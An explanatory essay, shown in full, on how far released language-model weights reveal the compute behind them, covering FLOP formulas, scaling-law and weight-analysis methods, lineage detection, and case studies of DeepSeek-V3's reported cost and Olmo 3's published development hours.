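# What Released Model Weights Cannot Show About Total Development Compute

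## What finished weights reveal about the compute behind them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, which means repeatedly running text through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights. The arithmetic this takes is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Governments are interested in compute because they can quantify it before anyone knows what a model can do. The EU AI Act imposes duties based on it, and a draft treaty would cap it.

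An inspector who has a model's published weights may want to know how much computation the developer used. This could mean the compute for the final training run, which directly produced those weights, or total development compute. The total also includes everything else the developer computed to make the model, such as experiments, failed runs and machine-written training data. Weights-only analysis, which uses the weights and their configuration file without the developer's records, can at best put rough bounds on the compute for the final training run.

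### Counting the arithmetic

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the computer carries out a forward pass, in which it multiplies the numbers that represent the text by the weights, layer after layer, and adds up the products. Nearly every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token.

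Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. At every layer this involves two calculations. One finds how the layer's inputs affected the error, so that the computation can continue to the layer before it, and the other finds how the layer's own weights affected it. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4N for the backward pass and 6N in all. For D training tokens:

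C ≈ 6 · N · D (training)

C ≈ 2 · N · D (generation)

In the generation formula, D is the number of tokens the model processes. The compute per token is the same whether the model is answering a user, writing training data or producing rollouts, which are the answers that developers score during reinforcement learning. In the training formula, D also counts tokens processed, so text used twice counts twice. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) calculates D for training as the number of tokens in each training step times the number of steps.

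Mixture-of-experts models need an adjustment because they contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary model with 10 billion. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual convention and sets N to the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token.

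The 6ND formula is an approximation even when N and D are exact. It ignores the part of the computation that grows with text length. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that it also ignores the overhead of routing tokens to experts and moving data between chips. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) calls its 6ND figures "an estimate, not a measured total", and the figure for its own model leaves out reinforcement learning.

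FLOP also differ from chip time. Real workloads reach only a fraction of a chip's peak computing rate, because processors spend time waiting for data. This fraction is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 1.8 × 10²² FLOP takes 12,500 chip-hours. At 20%, the same run takes 25,000 chip-hours and could produce identical weights. Comparing a figure in GPU-hours, energy or money with a figure in FLOP therefore requires knowing the utilisation, which cannot be determined from the weights.

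### The parameter count is in the file, the token count is not

N is easy to find. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe the common file format for weights: each file opens with a header that lists the name, number type and shape of every block of weights, so a reader can count the parameters from a few kilobytes. The configuration gives the architecture, including how many experts a model has and how many it uses per token. (Where a developer withholds the weights, even N is a matter of inference. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, derives lower bounds on it from how well a model completes famous texts.)

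Unlike N, D cannot be read from the size of the weights, because training on more text does not make them larger. Token counts disclosed by developers show that N is also a poor guide to D. The table applies 6ND to five models from *ÜberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 330 | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP |
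| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Granite-4.0 micro base | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 5,000 | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

Three models of the same size differ fifteenfold in training compute. The smallest model in the table took the most compute to train, nearly eight times as much as the largest.

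People who estimate compute for many models at once therefore look for D in the models' documentation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, draws on model cards, repository documentation and papers. *Limite 1B* has no published token count for the Qwen3.5 models, so it assumes the 36 trillion tokens reported for their predecessor. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (2026) assumes 20 tokens per parameter when it finds no public estimate, a ratio that matches a well-known 2022 experiment, and presents the result as only an order of magnitude. Even the order of magnitude may be wrong, since the default would give 34 billion tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, about a thousandth of the reported number.

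### Working back from the model's performance

The inspector can run the model and measure its loss, the size of its prediction errors on a body of text. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and as they see more tokens, and researchers describe the pattern with formulas called scaling laws. The usual form is the following:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set. The middle term is the penalty for limited size and the last is the penalty for limited data. Researchers find A, B, E, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve. With N read from the file and L measured, the inspector can solve for D:

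D ≈ [B / (L − E − A / N^α)]^(1/β)

Scaling-law papers use the law to predict loss. Using it in reverse, to estimate D from a measured loss, magnifies small errors. For illustration, if β = 0.3 and the data term, B / D^β, is 0.10, a combined uncertainty of ±0.02 in the measured loss and fitted constants puts the data term between 0.08 and 0.12. The highest D that fits is then almost four times the lowest. For a model trained much longer, whose data term is only 0.05, the same uncertainty widens the range to a factor of about 17. Since C is proportional to D, the compute estimate is uncertain by the same factor. The method is therefore weakest for small models with very long training, like Qwen3-1.7B.

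An uncertainty of 0.02 may also be optimistic, because the constants depend on the training data, which the inspector does not have. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) refits the law for every dataset it compares. Well-chosen data lowers the loss without extra tokens, and distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another, can do the same. Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, can raise or lower the loss on ordinary text. An inspector who assumes a typical training recipe will overestimate the number of training tokens if the developer's data was unusually good and underestimate it if the training was wasteful.

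The inspector could train comparison models instead of borrowing published constants, but they would have to be large. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such curves extrapolate, using success rates on benchmark problems in place of loss. Predictions for a 12-billion-parameter model became reliable only once the fit included models within about 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of its compute. If the same holds for loss, an inspector examining a suspect run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need comparison runs of 3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, which is on the scale of DatologyAI's full training run for its 8-billion-parameter model.

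### Looking for training length in the weights

Other researchers have looked for traces of training length in the weights themselves rather than in the loss. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) studied collections of image classifiers with known training histories and at most 4,970 parameters each. They trained an encoder to compress each network's weights into a short vector, then fitted a linear predictor to the vectors to estimate, among other things, the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data). Where the networks differed only in their random starting point, the predictor explained about 97% of the variation in epochs. In four collections where the optimiser, learning rate and other settings also varied, it explained 50 to 53% of the variation in epochs and only 16 to 35% of the variation in how much of the training data each network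 had seen. In a further collection of even smaller networks, where both settings and starting points varied, it explained 17% of the variation in epochs.

An inspector faces the hard version of this task, where the settings are unknown and the network is perhaps a hundred million times larger. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) list several successful predictors of accuracy and hyperparameters. But they also report that the size and variety of modern architectures make it hard to transfer methods from one kind of network to another, and that most methods need large collections of trained models to learn from. No such collection exists for frontier language models with known token counts.

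The result closest to a token count comes from image generation. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating how many images were used to fine-tune a model, meaning to give an existing model a short additional training. The method works on LoRA fine-tunes, which store the change to each weight matrix separately in a smaller form. Small image sets lead to overfitting and leave larger values in these stored changes. For each layer, the method finds the most similar example with a known dataset size, then picks the most common size across layers. It chose the right size from six options 86% of the time for sets of 1 to 50 images, and from five options 92% of the time for sets of 1 to 1,000 images.

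This is good evidence that weights can carry a trace of dataset size, but it is of limited use to an inspector. The example models shared the suspect's base model and nearly all of its recipe. When the researchers added mirror images to the training data, accuracy on the 1-to-50 range fell from 86% to 60%. They list estimating the size of a pre-training set as an open problem. Dataset size also does not determine compute. Their standard recipe ran for 1,200 steps regardless of the number of images, so a model tuned on one image took about as much arithmetic as one tuned on fifty.

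In late 2026 several groups began using AI agents to analyze network weights, with the agents writing and running their own code. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) tested whether agents could infer training length. They fine-tuned three small language models on the same data for 1, 3 and 10 epochs, disguised the weights by shuffling neurons, and asked eleven agents to identify the number of epochs used for each model. On a scale where 0 means no better than a guess made without the weights and 100 means a perfect answer, the best score was 41.1, from GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker agents overall. The strongest agent overall, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 31.8. With three models and one attempt at each, Luna's lead may well be luck. Three of the same agents scored 100 at finding layers that the researchers had transplanted from another model, but no agent came close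 to solving the training-length task, even though it offered only three options spread over a factor of ten.

Lack of skill at reading weights is an unlikely explanation. In Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi's *WeightBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on ten diagnostic tasks that it had to solve without running the network, such as naming the environment in which a small control network had learned. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) sorts its problems by what determines the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 448 instances in which the weights and the problem statement determined the answer. It failed 243 of the other 1,013, and in 228 of those the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra could not see.

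Finished weights do not establish the number of training tokens, D. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that anyone can invent a training history for a set of weights by claiming that the run started from those weights. Every finished model is therefore mathematically consistent with no training at all. Any conclusion an inspector draws about D depends on assumptions about how developers normally work, and better analysis of the weights does not remove those assumptions.

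### Ancestors leave traces, experiments do not

Finished weights can show that a model was built from another one. When a developer starts from an existing model's weights instead of from random numbers, the new model stays measurably close to the old one. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to detect such links between models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights. By one count, more than 60% of models there document no parent.

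The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It chooses which weights to sample from each matrix's role, layer and size, so that two models of the same shape always yield samples from the same positions. It then compares the suspect with each candidate ancestor in four ways:

- how the spread of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer;
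- the short vectors that rescale the signal within each layer;
- the sampled weights themselves, position by position;
- the largest singular values of the matrices, which stay the same when someone reorders the neurons.

A statistical model turns the four comparisons into a probability that one model descends from the other. At 0.90 or more the tool reports a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it leaves the case undecided. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent and on 107 pairings of unrelated models. It identified the right parent all 13 times and raised no false alarms, though they caution that this shows only an absence of errors in a small test. The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge, a model made by blending the weights of several others. For one merge, Monarch-7B, it estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against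 published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

If a suspect model's weights match an ancestor's, the inspector adds the ancestor's training compute to the total. For example, if the suspect is a fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP went into it before the fine-tune began. The inspector still has to get the ancestor's token count from documents.

The tool compares a model against a list of candidate ancestors, so it misses any ancestor that its developer never published. It can also fail when developers change the architecture. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had stretched a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Distillation is invisible to it "by construction", because a student model learns from its teacher's outputs and inherits none of its weights.

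Lineage tests also provide little evidence of how much training came after the split. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify model families from the distribution of eigenvalues in the weight matrices. They found nearly identical patterns in Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers made from Llama 3.1 by extensive post-training. Because pre-training fixes the signature and post-training hardly changes it, the signature is a good test of descent but useless for measuring post-training compute.

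An experiment that the developer discarded is even harder to detect. None of its weights went into the released model, so even a very sensitive comparison would find nothing to match.

### What the developer's records can add

An inspector who has the developer's cooperation can determine D much more reliably. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer hand over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run). The inspector retrains a few stretches between checkpoints and checks whether the results match the saved weights, within the small variation that hardware causes.

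Another test takes less compute and covers the whole run. Choi and colleagues found that a model fits text it has just trained on better than comparable unseen text, and that this advantage peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. If the developer claims to have trained on a stretch of data but skipped part of it, the peak is weaker than expected, and the inspector can estimate an upper limit on the skipped share from a small sample. To prevent the developer from inventing a training history, the test also requires the random starting weights and the order of the data to be fixed in a way the inspector can verify. The checks add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. Choi and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, and describe them as heuristics with no proof of security.

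Such a transcript would give the inspector N, D and the compute of the final training run with some confidence. But it covers only that run, so a developer can hand over a complete and honest transcript without disclosing fifty other runs.

### The hidden share

The compute outside the final training run falls into five categories:

- Ablations are trial runs that change or remove one element of the recipe to measure its effect.
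- Failed runs are those that crashed, went wrong or disappointed, and that the developer abandoned or started again.
- Teacher models are models whose outputs or output probabilities the developer used to train the released model.
- Synthetic data is training text that a model generated, and its cost includes the samples that the developer discarded.
- Auxiliary models do supporting work, like the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

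These items can take more compute than the training they serve. Suppose a developer has a 70-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens, keeps the best quarter, and trains a 3-billion-parameter model on it once. The writing takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 2ND formula, and the training takes 4.5 × 10²¹ by the 6ND formula. Both contribute to the small model's weights, but an inspector with a perfect estimate of its N and D would find only the training compute, which is about a thirtieth of the compute spent on writing.

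Two measures describe the gap. The hidden share is the fraction of total development compute used outside the final training run. The total-to-final ratio is total development compute divided by that run's compute. If the final run took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, ablations took 2 × 10²³, and failed runs and synthetic data took 1 × 10²³ each, the total is 10 × 10²³ FLOP, the hidden share is 40% and the total-to-final ratio is 1.67.

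Both measures depend on which compute is counted. Suppose the same model also learned from a teacher that took 20 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Attributing all of that to the student raises the total to 30 × 10²³ FLOP, the hidden share to 80% and the ratio to 5. A developer who trained five students from that teacher could reasonably attribute a fifth to each, which would lower the hidden share to 57% and the ratio to 2.3.

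## DeepSeek-V3: a reported final run and what the report left out

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. In December 2024 it released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts language model, with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The figure covers the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments. Analysts have tried to estimate a fuller cost from the size of the company's chip fleet or from their knowledge of how other laboratories work.

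### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. An H800 has the same computing power as the H100 sold elsewhere but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on this cluster, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, and pre-training ran through 14.8 trillion tokens. The rest is simple arithmetic:

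14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU-hours (pre-training)

2.664 million + 0.124 million = 2.788 million GPU-hours (with the later stages of training)

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour. Heise's *DeepSeek*, a German news report on the model's cost, points out that the total is a hypothetical rental bill, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. At $4 an hour, the estimate for the same computation would be $11 million, so GPU-hours are safer for comparisons.

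### Checking the final run

With N set to the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token, the 6ND formula gives the compute for pre-training:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, assumed a peak rate of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the 8-bit arithmetic in DeepSeek's recipe. At that peak rate, utilisation is about 23%.

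That is low, probably because of communication between chips. In 58 of V3's layers, each token goes to eight experts chosen from 256, and most of those experts are on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that just sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass would move about 10²⁰ bytes over the run, enough to occupy the cluster's network for 11 days. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass adds more traffic. Without countermeasures, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pre-training. DeepSeek overlapped communication with arithmetic and routed tokens to experts that were close together, but the chips were still idle much of the time.

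At 100% utilisation, the same computation would take about 610,000 GPU-hours, so a lower reported number would have been impossible. DeepSeek reported more than four times that many, and Epoch AI found no evidence that it had understated the cost. If anything, Epoch AI thought the run looked expensive for a model of this design.

This check relies on DeepSeek's own figures for both the token count and the GPU-hours, so it would miss a misreport that changed both in proportion. If the company had used twice as many tokens and twice as many GPU-hours, then halved both numbers in its report, the calculated utilisation would still be 23%. Epoch AI accepts the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens because it is in line with other models of this scale. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't measure how many tokens DeepSeek used.

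### What the weights contributed

The table shows where each input to the calculation comes from.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | Weights |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | Weights and configuration file |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | DeepSeek's report |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's report |
| Chip time | 2.788 million GPU-hours | DeepSeek's report |
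| Price | $2 per GPU-hour | Assumption in DeepSeek's report |

Anyone with the files can reproduce the first two rows. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters layer by layer from the shapes of the weight matrices. Each expert has about 44 million parameters. In each of 58 layers, a token passes through nine experts, eight chosen for that token and one that every token uses, for a total of 23 billion parameters. The attention blocks, where the model relates tokens to one another, add 11.4 billion, and the other parts add about 2 billion, bringing the sum to just under 37 billion.

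An inspector without DeepSeek's report would have to guess the number of training tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to V3's 671 billion total parameters and gets 13.4 trillion, 9% below the reported number. Its formulas predict a run of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, also close to what DeepSeek reported.

The match depends on the choice of parameter count. With the 37 billion active parameters, the same rule gives 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the real number. Using total parameters does not work reliably either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two later models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion total parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. The rule predicts 32 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, close to the 33 trillion DeepSeek reports, but it predicts 5.7 trillion for V4-Flash, where DeepSeek reports 32 trillion.

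### The exclusion and how it got lost

DeepSeek wrote that the $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

Much of the public discussion in January 2025 ignored this sentence. That month DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared that cheap Chinese models would threaten companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Many headlines presented about $6 million as the cost of V3, while other commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding its true costs. Both groups mistook the reported cost of the final run for a claim about the total cost.

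Heise quoted the exclusion in full, but the cost figure has continued to circulate without it. *LLMs4All*, a September 2025 survey of language models, gives the $5.6 million figure in its entry on V3 and does not mention the excluded work. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses V3 as its example of the habit of reducing training costs to a single dollar figure.

### The chip fleet as a ceiling

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is the best-known attempt at a fuller estimate. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. According to heise's account of the estimate, the other 30,000 were H20s, a later export model with much less computing power, and DeepSeek also had access to 10,000 older A100s. *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the servers cost about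 $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

They called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. The criticism is fair, because developing V3 required months of testing ideas that the final run then used. One was multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text and which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, V2.

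The $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either. It is 287 times DeepSeek's figure, but that ratio compares the purchase price of machines that last for years with the rent for some of them over eight weeks. Patel and colleagues also report that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and that the two used them for trading, research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Only some of the research and training was related to V3.

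A fleet estimate can provide a ceiling, because a company cannot use more chip time than its chips can supply. Running 20,000 H100s and H800s continuously for a year would give 175 million GPU-hours, 63 times the reported run. Adding the H20s and A100s, and generously counting each as an H800, raises this to 526 million GPU-hours, or 189 times the run. The real ceiling lies between these numbers, probably nearer the lower one because the H20 is much weaker.

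Even this is a rough ceiling. The estimate describes the fleet at the end of January 2025, a month after V3 came out, and DeepSeek may have had fewer chips while developing the model. No fleet runs without interruption for a year. But a year is an arbitrary window, and some of the V2 work that V3 depended on may have happened before that year began.

### An estimate from laboratory practice

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, instead reasoned from how laboratories develop models in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Laboratories avoid wasting large runs by first testing ideas on small models, typically thousands of them with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For Tülu 3, an earlier project, Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe, and a cost figure like DeepSeek's would count only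 one of them. Lambert concluded that the compute for V3's pre-training experiments was likely 2 to 4 times the reported number.

If the experiments alone took 2 to 4 times the reported number of GPU-hours, they used 5.6 to 11.2 million, the total-to-final ratio was 3 to 5, and the hidden share was 67 to 80%. The sentence could also mean that the total, including the final run, was 2 to 4 times the reported number, which would make the hidden share 50 to 75%.

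Lambert gives no calculation for the multiple, but describes typical experiments in enough detail for a rough test. The smallest train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, a thousand of the smallest would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4% of V3's final run. A thousand 7-billion-parameter models at 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.8 times the final run, and a thousand of the largest would take 13 times. The multiple of 2 to 4 is well within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible multiple. The multiple is best treated as the judgement of someone who has run such experiments, and it may be the best public estimate for V3.

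The table compares the estimates. The hidden shares in the last two rows assume that the whole fleet worked on V3 for a year, which it certainly did not.

| What is counted | GPU-hours | Total-to-final ratio | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, as DeepSeek reported it | 2.8 million | 1 | 0% |
| Final run plus experiments at 2 times the run | 8.4 million | 3 | 67% |
| Final run plus experiments at 4 times the run | 13.9 million | 5 | 80% |
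| One year of 20,000 H100s and H800s | 175 million | 63 | 98% |
| One year of 60,000 chips, all counted as H800s | 526 million | 189 | 99.5% |

The hard limits, the reported run and the fleet's capacity, are therefore a factor of 63 to 189 apart. A regulator who knew both still could not tell whether DeepSeek used twice as much compute on V3 as it reported or fifty times as much. Lambert's range is far narrower, but it is based on how other laboratories work, not on anything DeepSeek disclosed. It also leaves out the early version of R1 that generated some of V3's training data.

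Lambert also estimated that DeepSeek's computing costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year and that a year of the company's operations costs closer to $500 million. These figures are for the whole company, including staff, and are of little use for estimating the cost of any single model. Lambert defended publishing the cost of final runs because it lets researchers compare how efficiently different training methods turn compute into performance, but using that cost as the price of developing the model is a mistake. In a later edit, Lambert attributed this mistake mainly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what its figure excluded.

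### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues suggested that this was deliberate, because publishing the number would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI estimated from the training method that the first stage of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step, and named this as the largest uncertainty.

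DeepSeek published the answer in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described the model in Nature. The cost was $294,000, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks it down:

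| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high. Its FLOP figure for the first stage would have required the chips to run faster than the peak rate it had assumed, so at least one of its guesses must have been wrong. Epoch AI is an experienced group, and the run's algorithm and approximate number of steps were public, so estimates of experiments that nobody has described are likely to be worse.

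The breakdown also covers some compute that is invisible in R1's weights. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, using reinforcement learning alone. It then trained R1 from the same base model on data that included some answers from R1-Zero, which thus served as a teacher model. Training R1-Zero and creating the data took 72% of the 147,000 GPU-hours. The share falls below 4% if the total also includes the 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3.

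The cost table still leaves out some experiments. DeepSeek says it prepared for R1 by trying the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s, but the table counts only H800 time. The paper also reports an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, which the table does not list.

DeepSeek's later papers contain less about cost. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. If that percentage is based on V3's original pre-training, post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours, over twice as many as all of V3's training after pre-training. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, and used them to write training data for the final model. The paper does not make clear whether the reported budget includes these specialist models.

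For the V4 models, DeepSeek disclosed enough to estimate pre-training compute. The 6ND formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, about three times V3's run, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash. But the chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* on pre-training and post-training give no GPU-hours, dollar figure or total for experiments. They do describe work that a full count of compute would have to include. DeepSeek used more than ten teacher models to train a single student. The loss also jumped suddenly during pre-training, and engineers responded by restarting from an earlier state of the model. Each restart discarded some computation, which a 6ND estimate misses if the reported token count leaves out the discarded steps.

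DeepSeek could probably calculate the missing total. The V4 paper describes a scheduler for the company's GPU cluster that can interrupt any running job to make room for a more urgent one. To do this, the scheduler has to track which jobs are using which chips.

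## Olmo 3: a full record of where the compute went

Ai2, the research institute where Lambert worked on the Olmo models, has published the kind of total that DeepSeek left out. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours and energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of language models that Ai2 released in late 2025 with their training data, code and logs. The final training runs took 1.49 million hours on Nvidia H100s. Experiments, which the paper calls development, took 6.85 million. Ai2 also used 4.87 million hours on a different chip, AMD's MI250X, to generate training data.

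For the H100s alone, the hidden share was 82.2% and the total-to-final ratio was 5.6. An inspector with the weights of every Olmo 3 model, who also knew exactly how long each had trained, could have accounted for less than a fifth of the GPU-hours.

### What Ai2 counted

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and each size has two main versions. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both start from a shared base, which Ai2 pre-trained on a broad mix of text, trained further on a smaller set of better data (mid-training), extended to handle longer text, and fine-tuned on examples of written-out reasoning. Think then went through preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning. Instruct went through another round of fine-tuning, then the same two stages.

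Morrison and colleagues counted GPU-hours for each stage and logged the GPUs' power draw more than once a second. To estimate the electricity use of the whole data centre, they multiplied the GPUs' energy use by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and by 1.2 to account for cooling and other overheads. The first factor is a general estimate from Epoch AI, and the second comes from the data centre's operator. Errors in these factors would change the energy totals but not the GPU-hours.

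| Category | Chip-hours | Data-centre energy |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million (H100) | 1,950 MWh |
| Experiments | 6.85 million (H100) | 8,300 MWh |
| Data generation | 4.87 million (MI250X) | 2,030 MWh |

(The paper reports the last two energy figures as carbon emissions. The table converts them back at the paper's rate of 0.332 kg of CO₂ per kWh.)

The technical report *Olmo 3* can be used to check the largest item, the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter model. It describes a run on 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and then on 1,024 GPUs for 35 days, which comes to 977,000 GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues list 1.05 million for the same run, about 7% more. There is no second source for checking the compute used in the experiments.

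The line between final runs and experiments is partly a matter of judgement. When Ai2 fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples, it tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. It then averaged the weights from two of these runs to make the released model. Morrison and colleagues list two runs of about 9,000 GPU-hours each under final training, so they presumably count the other two as experiments. But all four runs were nearly identical, and Ai2 could choose between them only after finishing them.

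### Which stages needed the most experiments

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Experiments (GPU-hours) | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |
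| Reinforcement learning, generator | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

Pre-training has the lowest hidden share because the final runs are large and the developers could test most ideas on much smaller models. *Olmo 3* reports small-scale experiments of up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, an experiment of that size takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model.

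Mid-training has the highest hidden share for the opposite reason. A full mid-training run of the 7-billion-parameter model takes only 4,848 GPU-hours, so it is easy to repeat, and Ai2 had many sources of mathematics, code and question-answering data to choose from. It tested sources one at a time and then whole candidate mixtures. Experiments at this stage used 2.42 million GPU-hours, enough for about 500 full mid-training runs at the 7-billion scale.

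In every post-training stage, experiments took more than 91% of the hours. Ai2 repeated these stages with different learning rates, datasets and reward designs because there is less theory to predict which settings will work. Even so, *Olmo 3* says that reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive to test every choice of data and algorithm, so Ai2 settled on a data mixture with the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. A developer with more chips might have run more experiments and had a higher hidden share for a similar model.

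The percentages can mislead readers about where the hours went. Pre-training has the lowest hidden share and mid-training the highest, but together they account for 76% of all experimental GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning accounts for 19%, and the other two stages for 5%.

Lambert estimated that pre-training experiments for DeepSeek-V3 used 2 to 4 times the compute of the reported run. For Olmo 3, pre-training experiments took 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as the final pre-training runs, or 3.9 times as many if mid-training is included in both totals. Both ratios fall within Lambert's range, but they come from the only laboratory that has published its hours, and DeepSeek may work differently.

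### What an inspector would find

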